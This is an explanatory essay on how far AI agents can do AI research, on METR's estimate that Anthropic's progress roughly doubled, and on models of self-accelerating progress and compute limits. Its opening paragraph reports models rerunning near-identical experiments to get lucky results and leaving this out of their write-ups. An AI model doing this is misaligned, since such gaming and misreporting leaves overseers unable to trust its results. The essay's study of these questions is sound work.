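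Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that luck would make their methods look better. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention it at all. Mythos Preview had similarly run about 160 extra experiments at Anthropic, most on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement.

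Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer needed to invent a method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it but gave up. Neither fully matched the original, so implementing a known method was still difficult. The standard is demanding, though, because researchers publish the methods that work, and a typical human team with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either.

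In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

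The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. AI reviewers rejected every draft and identified many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

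Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review can be inconsistent too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. But scores as low as 1 and 2 are harder to attribute to bias or chance.

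The evidence from narrower tasks is more favorable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, when given a fairly vague prompt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small model faster and found that the stronger agents chose experiments better, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. AI can therefore do a lot of research when the goal is clear, but it still needs people to decide whether the results are good.

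### A faster pace at Anthropic

That has been enough to speed up progress at one developer, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main figures:

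| | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's capability index, the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI under other reasonable methods | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But it also reports that AI can't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So progress can evidently speed up a good deal while AI is still only helping researchers.

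The result seems to conflict with the scores of Anthropic's released models, which fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the difference to models that Anthropic has not released (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Mythos Preview's lead was worth about five months of ordinary progress, which would make a year that included the jump about 1.4 times as productive as usual. The jump alone therefore doesn't explain a figure of 1.9, but it could explain the lower figures that METR got with other methods.

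Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's judgment deserves some weight, since its staff saw that evidence, but the public figures alone are weaker evidence for a doubling.

### When progress speeds itself up

Doubling the pace of AI progress does not necessarily lead to another doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research and how much that research then improves AI.

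Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let Q be all the research effort so far. Suppose that S is proportional to Qʳ, so each doubling of Q multiplies S by 2ʳ. If AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice as much research each month, then

dQ/dt = cQʳ,

where c is a constant. Dividing by Q gives a growth rate of cQ^(r−1), which rises over time only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of research effort therefore has to more than double software efficiency. If it less than doubles it, discoveries get harder faster than the researchers improve, and growth slows down.

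The table shows what happens if the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

As with AI copies, growth is slow to take off just above the threshold. At r = 1.2, each doubling is only 11% shorter than the one before. (With r above 1, the equation eventually gives infinite efficiency, so physical limits must stop the process before then.)

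OpenAI's spending allows a rough estimate of r. Its budget for research compute was set to grow 1.8-fold in 2025, and performance per dollar was growing 1.49-fold a year, so its research compute grew about 2.7-fold. If software efficiency improves threefold a year, r is ln 3/ln 2.7, or about 1.1. A fourfold improvement gives 1.4, and the highest estimate, 60-fold, gives about 4. Research staff probably grew more slowly than compute, which would make r higher. Some of the measured improvement may have come from training larger models rather than research, which would make r lower.

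The lower estimates are close enough to 1 that modest errors could reverse the conclusion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the returns are "comfortably good enough" for growth to accelerate, unless a lack of compute holds it back.

### The compute bottleneck

That proviso matters because a million new AI researchers would still have to share the existing chips for their experiments. Economists often represent such a situation with a constant-elasticity formula,

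Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. The equation is the economists' weak-link model with two inputs, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as the number of AI researchers, L, grows. If K is 1 and α is 0.5, the pace of research, Y, therefore never passes 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the original pace.

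| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |

Forethought quotes a post in which Epoch AI argues for taking the bottom row seriously. Labor and equipment complement each other in much of the economy, and a study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch thinks a bottleneck that strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. It adds that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is only a guide. Forethought puts the range of economic estimates at −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings from about 2 to 100.

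Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labor many thousandfold. They also usually measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods ρ seems closer to zero, perhaps because businesses redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI systems doing research might think fast enough to do this in days or weeks.

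Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Abundant, skilled labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Forethought therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is its main reason for placing ρ between −0.2 and 0, but it is a judgment based on conversations with researchers, and a skeptic could accept a low ceiling instead.

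Forethought also questions what K measures. Researchers need experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. This matters even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Y is then the square root of L, so doubling labor alone raises research effort by only 41%, and growth accelerates only if r is greater than 2. If the number of experiments doubles too, research effort doubles, and growth again accelerates only if r is greater than 1. With r between 1.1 and 1.4, the outcome would depend entirely on whether experiments that use less compute are adequate for the research.

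A skeptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the latest training runs matter, and that the compute these need doesn't fall. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers can now run fewer experiments of that kind than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This answers the objection well for the past, but it doesn't show that researchers could learn enough from experiments a thousand times smaller than the systems they were designing. Forethought gives more weight to the possibility that some ways of improving AI, such as better software around existing models, don't need large experiments. Developers could then choose whichever way is least limited by compute.

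Anthropic's April estimate suggests a tighter bottleneck than Epoch's does. If 40-fold productivity would only double the pace of progress, then with equal weights ρ is about −1 and the ceiling is twofold. A fourfold gain in productivity then makes progress 1.6 times as fast and a ninefold gain makes it 1.8 times as fast, which is about what METR's figures attribute to AI. Anthropic would already be near its limit in that case, though it would still be far from it if ρ were −0.2. Progress at three or four times the old rate, with compute still on its usual trend, would be strong evidence against the twofold ceiling.

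Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point increase 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The early stages are also less certain than Forethought suggests, because across its range for ρ, a thousand times as much labor would make progress anywhere from 10 to 32 times as fast.

### Would the trends give warning?

2026 provides a partial test. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR published its estimate of 2 times. The change was therefore gradual enough to measure, but it surprised people who study the subject closely.

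People outside Anthropic saw the speedup late. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic's stock-market filing said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has.

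Capability scores also give late warning because, as Anthropic points out, a new model's improvement reflects help from earlier models, and its own contribution appears only in its successors. Anthropic's automated research tasks no longer help much either, because recent models pass nearly all of them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how companies do AI research. They could record how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to equipment instead of people. These figures could show that AI was replacing researchers even if AI systems had already reached the top scores on existing benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering.

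They would be less useful for predicting whether growth will then feed on itself. The second doubling of software efficiency comes less than three weeks sooner at r = 1.2 than at r = 1, and ordinary variation between model releases would hide that difference. The values of ρ in the table also give similar results until research labor has grown at least tenfold. So companies could know that the feedback was getting stronger without knowing whether it would accelerate or level off.

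The move to research without people might be easier to anticipate. Fermi's team watched a number that fell toward zero as the pile approached criticality, and the closest equivalent here is the share of research work that people still have to do. Repeated trials like those of Kirgis and colleagues would help track judgment, the hardest part of that work. Models now clearly fail at it. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, they also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If authors began to accept one agent-written paper in fifty, then one in twenty, developers would have some warning that whole projects would soon be worth delegating, provided someone kept paying experts to grade the failures.
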